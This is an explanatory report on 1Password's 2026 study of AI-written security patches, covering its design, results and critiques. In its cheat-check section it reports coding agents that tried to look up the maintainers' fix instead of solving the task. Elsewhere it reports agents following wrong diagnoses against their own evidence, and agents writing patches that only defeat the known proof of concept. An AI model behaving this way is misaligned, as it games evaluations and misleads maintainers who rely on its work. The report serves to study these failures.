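# How often AI-generated vulnerability patches fail: the 1Password study and the evidence around it

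## What a security patch must do, and where the "half fail" figure comes from

A security patch is a change to a program's source code meant to remove a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not allow. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all security patches. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of them, and security researchers disagree about how often those patches work. One widely quoted estimate is that about half fail.

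The estimate comes from Off-by-1 Labs, the security research group of the password-manager company 1Password. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Axel Mierczuk, Spencer Michaels and Keith Hoodlet (August 6, 2026), describes an experiment in which two leading models wrote thousands of patches for six recent vulnerabilities in open-source software. Of the 6,080 patches counted, 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both, according to 1Password's announcement of the paper, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Bressers (2026) interviewed Hoodlet, who heads the lab, for the October 12 podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

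A further 20.1% of the patches closed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the software behaved, which left 26.0% with nothing wrong. In *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, written for the Japanese news site ITmedia, 山下 (2026) counted the behaviour-changing patches as defective too, and so reported a failure rate of three in four instead of about half.

### A flaw, from discovery to repair

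Suppose a small company runs a file server where customers log in and download documents from a shared folder. They can use a web link, a phone app, or a button that packs several files into one archive, and each method has its own code, called a download handler. Every handler passes the file name it receives from the customer's device to the same short function, which appends the name to the folder's path. For example, `invoice.pdf` becomes `/srv/shared/invoice.pdf`.

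Nobody thought about a customer who asks for `../../etc/passwd`. Two dots mean "one folder up", so this name leads out of the shared folder and to the list of the computer's user accounts. A researcher notices, sends that request through the web page, and gets the list. The request is a *proof of concept*, an input or script that shows an attacker can trigger the vulnerability. (An *exploit* is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw, and security people often use the two terms interchangeably.) The researcher used the web page, but the underlying mistake, called the *root cause*, is in the function that all the handlers share, which accepts any name without checking it.

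If many organisations used this server, the flaw would probably get a *CVE*, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a number such as CVE-2026-31431. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 93,450 entries were published in 2026, up to early November. Five of the six vulnerabilities in the 1Password study have CVE numbers. The sixth, in Google's Gemini CLI, has an identifier from GitHub's own list of advisories, although Mierczuk and colleagues call all six CVEs for short.

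Many entries also carry a severity score under the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, or CVSS. It runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, what access the attacker needs first, and how much damage follows. A flaw in the mail server Exim that lets a stranger run commands without logging in scores 9.8. "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux kernel, scores 7.8 because the attacker must already have access to the machine. The six flaws in the study average 9.1. Hoodlet told Bressers that the team wanted flaws serious enough that defenders would want a fix quickly and so turn to a language model. The score is a poor guide to how hard a flaw is to repair, since even a catastrophic one can have a one-line fix.

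The people who look after open-source software, its maintainers, eventually publish their own patch. Programmers call this the *upstream fix* because everybody who builds on the software takes changes from the maintainers. Mierczuk and colleagues used the upstream fixes as the baseline for judging the models' patches and did not allow the models to look at them.

### Three demands on a patch

The file server's engineer reads the researcher's report and adds a line to the web-page handler that rejects any name starting with `../`. When the engineer repeats the researcher's request, the server rejects it. But anyone can still get the account list through the phone app or the archive button. An attacker can also still get it through the web page by requesting `drafts/../../../etc/passwd`, where `drafts` is an ordinary subfolder. A patch has to close every route to the flaw, and this one blocks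 only one form of the request on one route. A patch that blocks the known route but leaves the flaw itself in place is *fragile*.

A second attempt correctly puts the check in the shared function, but it also lists refused requests on the administrator's page, printing each file name exactly as it arrived. An attacker can now send a script as the "file name", and the administrator's browser will run it. The patch has fixed the original vulnerability and introduced a new one. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas imagines a program with a finite number of vulnerabilities, which falls by one with each fix. He adds that it would be hard to keep the number at zero, since any change to the code can introduce a vulnerability, "including vulnerability fixes themselves".

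A patch must also preserve legitimate behaviour. In a third attempt, the function rejects every name containing a slash. This stops the attack through all the handlers, but it blocks customers from every document in a subfolder. They will soon complain, and somebody may remove the patch to stop the complaints.

A clean, short fix is to make the function resolve the requested name to its actual path and reject the name unless that path is inside the shared folder. Subfolders still work, and the handlers are safe because they all depend on this function.

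In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler sets the same three requirements for a repair: it must fully fix the vulnerability, introduce no others, and not interfere with how the system works. Mierczuk and colleagues define success similarly, as "full remediation of all known exploit paths with no erroneous changes to application behavior". Their definition is limited to known exploit paths because a grader can check a patch only against those.

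### Why a patch does not prove itself

Someone who claims to have found a vulnerability needs only one input that works. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes an exploit that one of its models built against wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. The exploit would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, and anyone with the old version of the library can run it to check. A working exploit is about the best evidence there is that a flaw exists, though people may still disagree about how serious the flaw is. Of 1,752 findings in open-source code that the same model had rated as high or critical severity, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

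A vulnerability is fixed only when no input can exploit it. Rerunning the proof of concept covers one of an enormous number of possible inputs. The project's existing tests cover only the cases its developers thought of, which did not include this flaw. To be confident in a fix, someone who knows the code has to understand the root cause and then look for other ways to reach it, which is slow.

Established software teams also release incomplete patches. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case in Roundcube, an open-source webmail program. An attacker could trick the Roundcube server into fetching internal network addresses that outsiders cannot reach. In March 2026 the developers blocked links to such addresses, but the check missed other ways of writing the same address and domain names that point to it. They closed those gaps with fixes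 for three more CVEs, in May, July and August. In February, Microsoft patched a Windows Shell flaw that a hacking group was already exploiting. The security company Akamai found a way around the patch. Microsoft fixed the bypass in April, and the US government added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

Oren Yomtov, whose research Markovic reports, searched published CVE records and GitHub's reviewed advisories for fixes that a later notice declared incomplete or open to bypass. The rate was low and steady for years, but in 2026 the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported broken rose about eightfold. Yomtov's search did not sort fixes by who or what wrote them, so it can't show whether AI-written patches caused the rise. He also found that fixes for bugs under active attack are reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, probably, he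 thinks, because more people study them. More scrutiny might also explain part of the eightfold rise. His data show that incomplete fixes are an old problem, but they don't provide a human failure rate to compare with the 53.9%, because most bad patches are presumably never re-examined.

### Coding agents and the backlog of 2026

The models in the 1Password study worked as *coding agents*, which are language models run in a program that lets them read files, edit code and run commands. Anthropic's is called Claude Code and OpenAI's is called Codex. Given the report about the file server, an agent might search the code for the download handlers, read the function they share, edit it, start the server, and send the researcher's request again. If the server still returns the account list, the agent tries something else. It can do all this without a person watching. 1Password put the average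 cost of writing a patch and having models check it at $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other. Neither figure includes the work of confirming that the patch is right.

In 2026, defenders had a pressing reason to want patches that took less work, because AI had become good at finding vulnerabilities and the people who had to deal with the findings could not keep up. Aas, whose organisation, ISRG, runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, dates this change to early 2026. He writes that an AI-generated vulnerability report sent to an open-source project in 2025 was quite likely "slop", while one sent in 2026 probably points to a real bug, even if it often gets the severity wrong. This is better for security but gives maintainers more work, since they have to patch the real bugs.

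On April 7, 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic wrote that finding flaws used to limit progress, but that verifying, disclosing and patching them now did. Of an estimated 530 serious bugs it had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

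The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had yet to run, which explained part of the shortfall. By November it explained less. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public dashboard for November 2 listed 37,966 findings, with 5,087 of them reported to maintainers and 629 with a published fix. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a failure. Cornelißen attributes the gap to VulnCheck's use of a narrower label in Anthropic's records, which misses many fixes that maintainers have already released. Even on the higher count, about one reported flaw in eight has a fix, and most findings have never reached a maintainer. Anthropic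 calls human review the rate-limiting step.

OpenAI's counterpart, Project Daybreak, combines AI models with security researchers, maintainers and industry partners to find, confirm and fix flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*. OpenAI expanded it in June with a programme that helps open-source projects with patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) argues that "discovery alone does not protect users". The security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in the programme, describes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) a "firehose" of findings that maintainers have to sort into real flaws and plausible false alarms.

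A coding agent can relieve this backlog only if somebody can tell its good patches from its bad ones. Otherwise, maintainers have to check patches as well as reports. Anthropic says companies used one of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many of the patches would meet all three demands.

Hoodlet told Bressers that his team began the study because Mythos was about to bring defenders many more vulnerabilities, and they wanted to know how well language models could repair them. Much of the existing research tested models on flaws that were six to eighteen months old. By then the upstream fix is often in the models' training data, so a model may be reproducing it. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet summarizes the team's finding: "generating a patch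 isn’t the same as fixing a vulnerability".

The study and the argument over it took up about five months of 2026:

- **May 20:** The team begins work, expecting the models to leave the flaw open or add a new one more than 30% of the time.
- **August 6:** 1Password publishes the paper and the announcement with the 53.9% figure.
- **September:** Critics respond. Davi Ottenheimer attacks the grading in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. Trail of Bits, by then OpenAI's partner on patching, publishes its own critique on September 15, and Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, follows on September 22.
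- **October 12:** Bressers releases the interview with Hoodlet.
- **October 26:** 1Password revises the paper. Hoodlet is not an author of the changes. The new title, which 山下 cites, limits the claim to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities".

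## How the 1Password experiment was built

Two documents describe the experiment. In the August version of the paper, Mierczuk and colleagues explain how they chose the vulnerabilities and how their testing software works. The October 26 revision of 1Password's announcement gives the number of prompts and repeats, the effort settings and the definitions of the outcomes. The totals did not change between versions. *Model-generated patches*, a summary of the original announcement by the technology company noze, lists the same 540 patches per vulnerability and model, 6,480 in all, with 400 left out of the analysis.

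The hypothesis changed between the August paper and the updated announcement in October. In the August paper, the team predicted a failure rate above 30%. In the October announcement, they expected a success rate above 67%, where success also means no erroneous change to the software's behaviour. These predictions are nearly opposite. If 20% of patches had failed and another 5% had wrongly changed behaviour, the August hypothesis would have been wrong and the October one right. In fact 53.9% failed and 26.0% were clean, so the August hypothesis was right and the October one wrong. The results therefore look even worse than a pessimistic team expected in the August paper, but short of an optimistic team's expectations in the October announcement.

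### Six recent and difficult vulnerabilities

The August paper lists five criteria for choosing a vulnerability:

- The software had to be open source, so that the agent could read all the code and its documentation.
- The flaw had to be serious and the software widely used. An attacker had to be able to read secrets, tamper with data or systems, or put a service out of action.
- The maintainers had to have published a fix already.
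- The flaw had to be very recent, so that the models were unlikely to have met it in training.
- The upstream fix had to be complicated. It had to touch several files, functions or code paths, and the changes could not be trivial.

Six vulnerabilities made the list:

| Software | Identifier | Disclosed in 2026 | CVSS score | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI | CVE-2026-22738 | March 26 | 9.8 | Remote code execution without a login |
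| Apache ActiveMQ | CVE-2026-34197 | April 7 | 8.8 | Remote code execution by a logged-in user |
| Gemini CLI | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g | April 23 | 10.0 | Code execution that bypasses a trust check, through prompt injection |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | CVE-2026-31431 | April 29 | 7.8 | Local privilege escalation |
| Google Chrome | CVE-2026-8512 | May 12 | 8.3 | Sandbox escape that needs some action by the user |
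| Exim | CVE-2026-45185 | May 12 | 9.8 | Remote code execution without a login |

*Remote code execution* means that an attacker can run commands on somebody else's machine over a network. Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, had this problem because text from users could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs, and the mail server Exim had it too. The flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, involved *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read.

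Copy Fail lets somebody with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of the machine. The Chrome flaw affected only Macs and was in the code that gives web pages access to files. That code could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, a mistake called *use-after-free*. An attacker could exploit this to escape the *sandbox*, the restricted environment that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer.

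The six differ in programming language as well as in kind. The Linux kernel and Exim are mostly C, Chrome is mostly C++, Spring AI and ActiveMQ are Java, and Gemini CLI is TypeScript, so a weakness in one language could not explain the whole result. But with so few cases, the study can't separate the effect of language from that of the bug or project.

The recency rule guards against memorised fixes. Bressers gave Hoodlet an example from his own tests. He had pasted an entry from a contest for deliberately confusing C programs into a small model on his own computer to see if the code would fool it. The model recognised the entry and named the contest. Camporese and Massacci (2025) suspected that similar leaks, and prompts that gave the exact location of the flaw, had inflated earlier results on automated vulnerability repair. They set out to repeat earlier work but deliberately give the model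 inaccurate locations.

When the 1Password team began work on May 20, the oldest of the six flaws in its study had been public for 55 days and the newest two for eight. The models were therefore unlikely to have memorised the fixes, although the team only inferred this from the dates. A model could still cheat by looking up a fix online, because the third criterion guaranteed that one was available.

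The complexity rule most limits how far the result applies. Hoodlet told Bressers that this criterion was "surprisingly very important" and said it required a patch to touch more than one code file, not counting tests. The paper's wording is a little looser, since a change to two functions in one file could qualify. Under either definition, the team picked bugs that are hard to fix. Trail of Bits (2026), in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, objects that a general failure rate needs a representative sample. Wheeler notes that the paper clearly states the restriction to complex flaws and that news summaries often omitted it.

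The experiment also included no simple bugs for comparison. Testing the models on six easy flaws under the same conditions would have shown how much of the failure came from complexity and how much from the prompts, settings or grading. No human developers attempted the same six repairs either. flyingpenguin's critique emphasizes this missing human baseline, which is a fair objection to anyone who takes the 53.9% to mean that people would have done better.

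### Models and settings

Two coding agents generated the patches: OpenAI's Codex, running ChatGPT 5.5 (OpenAI calls it GPT-5.5), and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. Mierczuk and colleagues chose them because the two companies' models account for most language-model use among professional developers. Stronger models already existed when the paper came out. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the team did not test Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

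Both models ran under access programmes for security work, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The companies normally restrict what their models will do with vulnerabilities, because a defender's request to reproduce an attack looks much like a criminal's. The programmes loosen those restrictions for vetted users. Without them, the failures might have included refusals as well as bad patches.

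The team otherwise kept the default settings, including the one for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. According to the updated announcement, ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium effort and Opus 4.8 at high. OpenAI recommends medium as a balanced starting point in its documentation and advises developers to go higher only when their own tests show a gain worth the extra time and cost. 1Password says it wanted to model plausible constraints on developers, including default settings and cost limits. That is a reasonable aim, but the results don't show the best the models can do, and the team did not test how more effort would change them.

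The difference in effort is one reason not to treat the experiment as a contest between the two models. The authors also reject that reading, writing that they used each model to balance the other's possible biases, that the two had more similarities than differences, and that any ranking would probably not last as new versions came out. flyingpenguin replies that the August paper nevertheless has ten tables broken down by product. A reader can find a winner in such tables, even though the experiment was not set up to produce one.

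### From bug specification to patch

The team ran the experiment with its own software, also named FLAWED, which it built with help from Claude Code. 1Password has released the code and data on GitHub in a repository of the same name. The August paper describes the steps.

First, a person writes a *bug specification*, which describes the vulnerability and its upstream fix, partly in prose and partly as structured data. It also contains the instructions and tools for the agent that will write the patch, and it can include a *reproducer*, a script that tests the running software for the flaw. The upstream fix is included only for the graders.

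The software then starts many patching attempts in parallel. Each runs in its own container with a separate copy of the code, so one attempt can't affect another. Each attempt also has a mode, which sets what the agent may do and what counts as finished, and a prompt, which contains the information the agent starts with.

The abstract of the August paper names three modes. In *one-shot patching*, the agent gets a single attempt. In *validator-assisted iteration*, it writes a patch, gets the result of a check and tries again if the check fails. In *free-form exploration*, it can freely investigate the code and test its ideas. The first mode resembles asking a chatbot for a fix and pasting in the answer, while the other two are closer to how people normally use coding agents.

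Trail of Bits examined the published code and data and found that one mode forbids the agent from building or running the software, so the agent had to get the patch right just by reading. This mode accounts for 36% of the data and is almost certainly the one-shot mode, since the other two depend on feedback.

Trail of Bits also found that agents with a proof of concept were told to stop once their patch defeated it, while the grader considered routes that the proof of concept didn't use. On the file server, an agent could stop after adding the web-page filter, and the grader would then fail the patch because it didn't cover the phone app. A security engineer would want the agent to look for other routes without being asked. The grade would therefore be correct, but it would partly reflect the instruction to stop.

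### Nine ways of asking

The team tried to cover the different ways developers describe bugs by using nine prompt templates, which it tailored to each vulnerability. According to the August abstract, the templates differ in the developer's communication style, the instructions, the tool output, and how complete and correct the information is.

The guidance given to the agent ranges from what the updated announcement calls "carefully-vetted, known-correct fix guidance" to false information about the root cause or the direction the fix should take. Trail of Bits counted two templates out of nine that tell the agent to apply the wrong fix. For the file server, the developer in such a prompt might wrongly blame the web page's code and ask for a filter there. To produce a good patch, the agent has to notice the developer's mistake and depart from the request.

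Camporese and Massacci also put errors into their prompts, but they did so to test whether earlier successes had depended on leaked fixes or perfect locations. 1Password did so to simulate developers who get the diagnosis wrong. This does happen, and an agent that follows bad advice without comment is a real risk. But the averaging is a problem because each template received the same number of attempts. The two templates with wrong instructions therefore make up 22% of the experiment, and nobody has shown that developers give wrong instructions that often. With only one such template, the same models would probably have had a better headline figure.

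Trail of Bits reports that agents were also instructed to leave the project's existing tests unchanged, although a correct fix sometimes makes an old test obsolete.

### Five possible outcomes

The graders sorted each patch into one of five classes, S1 to S5 (S stands for "scenario"). The definitions below follow the updated announcement, and the examples apply them to the file server.

| Class | What the patch does | Example |
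|---|---|---|
| S1 | Closes the vulnerability and changes nothing else | Resolves each name to its actual path and checks that the path is inside the shared folder |
| S2 | Closes the vulnerability but wrongly changes the software's behaviour | Rejects every name that contains a slash |
| S3 | Leaves the vulnerability open | Filters names in the web-page handler only |
| S4 | Closes the vulnerability but adds a new one | Checks names in the shared function, but prints refused names unsafely on the administrator's page |
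| S5 | Leaves the vulnerability open and adds a new one | Filters names in the web-page handler only and prints refused names unsafely |

S1 is the clean fix. The headline 53.9% combines S3, S4 and S5, so it includes some patches that closed the original vulnerability.

S1 and S2 are the hardest to tell apart because every security patch changes behaviour to some extent. For example, a good patch stops the file server from handing out the account list. The original announcement, as quoted by noze, defined S2 as a complete fix that "alters application behavior", which taken literally would cover almost any repair. The updated text refers instead to "erroneous changes", consistent with the definition of success already used in the August paper. 1Password's examples of S2 include patches that subtly changed how the software parses expressions, rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones,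 or replaced an allowlist, which accepts only what is on it, with a denylist, which accepts everything except what is on it.

The team recorded fragility as a separate property of S1 and S2 patches rather than as its own class. A fragile patch can still count as S1 or S2 if the grader finds no other way to exploit the vulnerability, so a clean fix in the study's sense is not necessarily robust.

### Two graders for every patch

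The team had the models grade the patches because there were thousands to classify. The model that wrote a patch graded it first, with a separate prompt and *fresh context*, meaning it had no record of the session in which it wrote the patch. This keeps the grader from relying on its earlier explanation of why the patch works, but the model can still miss the same problem in both roles. If it failed to think of the phone app while writing the patch, it may well fail to think of it while grading.

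The other model then graded the same patch. The authors had found systematic differences in how the two models judged their own work, and hoped a second grader would compensate. According to flyingpenguin, both graders had instructions to treat the upstream fix as correct, which caused trouble with Copy Fail, whose first upstream fix contained an error.

The published rates average the two models' grades with equal weight. Since S1 to S5 are labels, this must mean averaging the share of patches in each class. If Claude put 30 of 100 patches in S1 and ChatGPT put 20 there, the published share would be 25%, even though at most 20 patches could have an S1 grade from both. The 26.0% for clean fixes is this kind of average, not the share of patches that both graders approved.

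After the models graded the patches, the software flagged their disagreements for the authors, who reviewed some of the patches by hand. The headline rates are based on the models' grades, and the authors' verdicts serve as a check on them. Several people outside the team also reviewed the research before publication, including Casey Ellis, Jason Haddix and Mike Shema. Hussain objects to the authors calling this "peer review", which normally means the formal process at a journal or conference.

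### From 6,480 attempts to 6,080

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same prompt, so a single attempt says little about how often it succeeds. The team therefore repeated every combination of mode and prompt 20 times, for each vulnerability and each model:

3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 repeats × 6 vulnerabilities × 2 models = 6,480 attempts

At 1Password's average costs for writing and checking a patch, the whole experiment would have cost about $16,000. Each vulnerability received 1,080 attempts, enough to estimate how well these two models patch it under these conditions. But the sample size for generalizing to the thousands of bugs that developers repair each year is six, and more attempts would not make those six more typical.

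The last step, the *cheat check*, searched the transcript of each attempt for signs that the agent had tried to look up the upstream fix. It flagged 400 attempts, about 6%. The authors left these out of the outcome rates and reported them separately, because cheating tends to raise the share of clean fixes. Some of the agents must therefore have found the fix. Almost none of the flagged attempts can have come from the mode that forbids running code. That mode started with 2,160 attempts, a third of the total, and it makes up 36% of the 6,080 that remain, which is possible only if nearly all of its attempts were kept.

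The reliability of the check is unclear. According to the caption of the paper's process diagram, asterisks mark the steps that agents carried out, but Hussain noticed that the diagram has none. A language model probably read the transcripts, and it could have missed some cheating or flagged an innocent search. The released dataset contains all 6,480 patches, including the 400 excluded ones, so anyone who doubts the exclusions can redo the analysis.

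## What the study reported

After the cheat check, 6,080 patches remained. The table shows the share in each of the five classes, averaged across the two graders. The shares for clean and behaviour-changing fixes come from 1Password's announcement, and the other three come from TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

| Class | Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Clean fix | 26.0% |
| S2 | Behaviour-changing fix | 20.1% |
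| S3 | Vulnerability still open | 49.3% |
| S4 | Vulnerability closed, new one added | 2.3% |
| S5 | Vulnerability still open, new one added | 2.2% |

Because of rounding, the last three add up to 53.8% instead of the published 53.9%. Nearly all of the failures are patches that didn't close the flaw. In 4.5% of cases (S4 and S5 together), the patch added a new flaw, though critics say the graders missed many of these.

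### Which half doesn't work

Journalists took at least four headline figures from these results. The 26% is the success rate under the study's definition, which accepts only clean fixes. ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Security Patches Fail 74% of the Time, Study Reveals* (2026) counted all other patches as failures. That 74% includes both patches that stop the attack but reject some valid input and patches that let the attacker in.

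CyberScoop reported a success rate of 47%, which it described as the share of patches that fully fixed the vulnerability without introducing new problems. No combination of classes adds up to exactly 47%. The closest is S1 plus S2, at 46.1%, so the reporter may have dropped the decimal from 53.9% and subtracted 53 from 100. The article then quotes the authors' definition of success, which excludes S2 and would give a rate of 26%.

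The "half" in the title of Bressers's podcast is almost certainly the 53.9%. 1Password leads with that figure, and Hoodlet used it, with the qualification "when complex patches are required", when he summarised the paper for SecurityBrief UK. A listener may take "doesn't work" to mean only that a patch leaves the original flaw open. Such patches make up 51.5% (S3 plus S5), so "half" is fair on that reading too.

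For a company worried about intruders, 53.9% is the more useful failure rate, because an S2 patch keeps them out. The 74% rate is more useful to a maintainer deciding whether to accept a patch, since an S2 patch needs more work before it can go to users.

### Good and bad advice

The prompts in the experiment ranged from accurate to misleading. According to 1Password's revised announcement, the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the agent received only vetted, correct guidance and fell to 15% when the prompt was wrong about the root cause or the direction of the fix.

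Reports on the August paper show a much wider gap. eSecurityPlanet and flyingpenguin both quote success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. eSecurityPlanet also reports 50.4% for prompts with no guidance.

The 65.0% and the 31% can't both be rates of clean fixes. The higher figure probably counts every patch that closed the flaw, including those that wrongly changed behaviour. The best evidence for this comes from 山下, who worked from the revised paper and reports clean-fix rates of 24.7% without guidance on the fix and 7.4% with a plausible but wrong suggestion. Each is about half the matching August figure, just as 31% is about half of 65.0%. That ratio is plausible because a little over half of the patches in S1 and S2 were clean across the whole study.

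| Guidance in the prompt | Closed the flaw (probable meaning) | Clean fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% (山下) or 15% (1Password) |

The clean-fix rates that 1Password and 山下 give for wrong guidance, 15% and 7.4%, are hard to reconcile. 1Password may have compared the 15.2% rate for all fixes with the 31% rate for clean fixes. Alternatively, its 15% may be a true clean-fix rate that covers prompts with either a wrong root cause or a wrong fix, while 山下's 7.4% covers only prompts with a wrong fix. The published summaries don't show which explanation is correct. If 1Password did mix the two measures, its announcement understates the harm of bad advice, because the clean-fix rate would have fallen from 31% to 7.4%, a factor of about four instead of two.

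In both cases, wrong guidance hurt more than correct guidance helped. Compared with no guidance, correct guidance raised the August success rate by about 15 percentage points, and wrong guidance lowered it by 35. The study therefore advises developers not to pass on a diagnosis they are unsure of, eSecurityPlanet reports. For example, a developer who only suspects that the flaw is in the file server's web-page handler would do better to send the agent the researcher's report without mentioning the suspicion.

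The misleading prompts also raised the overall failure rate. If the 15.2% figure covers exactly the two templates with wrong instructions, then the other seven closed the flaw in about 55% of cases, and the failure rate without the misleading prompts would be roughly 45% instead of 53.9%.

The agents often had the evidence to correct a wrong prompt. eSecurityPlanet and 山下 report cases where an agent followed its instructions even though its own searches or tests contradicted them. On the file server, such an agent would find the unsafe function that all the handlers share and still filter only the web page. 山下 adds that running without supervision may strengthen the models' tendency to go along with the user.

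TechRadar repeats the authors' view that people are better at catching bad guidance. This may well be true, but flyingpenguin points out that the authors based it on experience, not measurement. Still, flyingpenguin accepts the result on the effect of guidance itself, reasoning that grading errors could not explain a fifty-point gap.

More detailed prompts also raised the success rate, from 51.8% to 76.3% with the most detailed ones, according to eSecurityPlanet. This is probably again the share of patches that closed the original flaw, whether or not they introduced another. The extra detail did little to stop the models from adding new vulnerabilities, possibly because a fuller description of a bug helps the agent find where to make its change but not predict what else the change might break.

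### Some flaws were much harder than others

The averages combine results for six vulnerabilities. 1Password's announcement says that clean-fix rates "varied considerably" among them but doesn't give the rate for each.

The 26% average may not apply to any particular bug. The models could have cleanly fixed each of the six flaws about a quarter of the time, or fixed two of them 78% of the time and the other four never. If every flaw had a 26% chance, a team that made four attempts would have a 70% chance of getting at least one clean patch. If four of the flaws were beyond the models, more attempts at those four would only produce more bad patches. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between.

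Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automated tools can easily patch some flaws, such as *SQL injection*, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. *Cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker runs a script in someone else's browser, is harder to patch because there can be several ways to exploit the same flaw. He thinks patching it requires a human, more context, or both.

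Hoodlet named another factor in his interview with Bressers, saying the team had "begun to see a trend" that patches seem to go worse when they have to touch more than one code file. This is a plausible explanation for part of the failure rate, because an agent repairing a flaw across several files first has to discover that the other files matter. 山下 lists overlooking related code in another file among the common failures. But the experiment is a weak test of the idea because it had no simple bugs for comparison.

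### How the patches failed

The name FLAWED came from a team member's remark. Hoodlet told Bressers that the team was looking for a word for what the models had produced, and a colleague called the patches "fix-like artifacts" because they looked like fixes but weren't. The patches failed in a few recurring ways.

**Fixing only the route in the proof of concept.** The agent receives a script that shows one way to trigger the flaw, blocks that way, and overlooks neighbouring code with the same mistake. The study calls this "tunnel vision", according to eSecurityPlanet. The filter on the file server's web page was one such patch. flyingpenguin, who rejects the study's headline numbers, accepts this finding because it comes from reading the patches and doesn't depend on the models' grades.

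Many of the patches for the Chrome flaw, in which the program uses memory after releasing it, had the right overall design. But flyingpenguin cites a passage in the August paper reporting that between 38.5% and 41.9% of those patches moved the flaw into a *callback*, a function that one part of a program hands to another to run later. If the memory has been released by the time the callback runs, the program still makes the same mistake. Such a patch can look very convincing to a reviewer because its structure resembles the correct fix.

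**Adding a guard instead of removing the cause.** 1Password's main example is Spring AI, where text from users could reach an *expression evaluator*, a component that evaluates a short piece of text as a formula. This evaluator could also run other code.

Suppose an application built on such a framework lets employees search documents by department. It inserts whatever the employee types into an expression such as `department == 'sales'` and passes the expression to the evaluator. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by code, the quotation mark ends the department name early, and the evaluator runs the code as part of the expression.

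Both models often responded by *escaping* selected characters, which means marking them so the program treats them as ordinary text. In the example, the patch would put a backslash before every quotation mark. The attacker's text would then stay inside the department name, and the proof of concept would stop working.

The evaluator could still run code, so the patch would work only as long as its list of dangerous characters was complete and every piece of text was escaped. An attacker might find a character missing from the list, or a developer might later add a search by author and forget to escape the name. According to 1Password, the correct fix is to replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't do the dangerous things. In the example, a restricted evaluator could still compare department names but couldn't run the attacker's code, even if the text reached it.

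One patch in five closed the flaw but wrongly changed the software's behaviour for legitimate users. Some of these patches rejected valid input. An agent that checks its work mainly against an attack can easily make this mistake, because rejecting all input would stop every attack.

Others replaced an allowlist with a denylist, which can also weaken security. If the file server accepted only names ending in `.pdf` or `.docx`, it would reject every other kind of file. If it used a list of forbidden endings instead, it would accept any kind of file that nobody had thought to forbid.

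### How many fixes would last

The Spring AI patches that escaped characters were fragile, as were more than a third of all patches in S1 and S2 (about 37.5%, according to eSecurityPlanet).

Hoodlet told eSecurityPlanet that after removing the fragile ones, "only about 17% of the Scenario 1 patches" dealt with the root cause. Taken literally, this would mean 17% of the 26.0%, or about 4% of all patches. 1Password's own web page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, gives 17% as the share of all AI-generated patches that fix the flaw robustly, and this is almost certainly right. If 37.5% of the 26.0% were fragile, about 16% of all patches would remain. The figure would be 17% if clean fixes were fragile slightly less often than behaviour-changing ones.

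By the strictest standard, about one patch in six was good. But a fragile patch can still be useful. An engineer whose system is under attack might reasonably install the escaping patch today and replace the evaluator next week. Fragility is a bigger problem if nobody completes the fix later, or if nobody notices that the patch is fragile.

### Is an unreviewed patch worse than none?

The August abstract concludes that highly automated patching is more likely to change behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known ones. This follows from the outcome rates if "fix" means a clean fix, since 74% is more than 26%. The paper also makes a stronger claim, quoted by TechRadar, that the expected value of an AI-written patch without human review is "a net-negative by a considerable margin".

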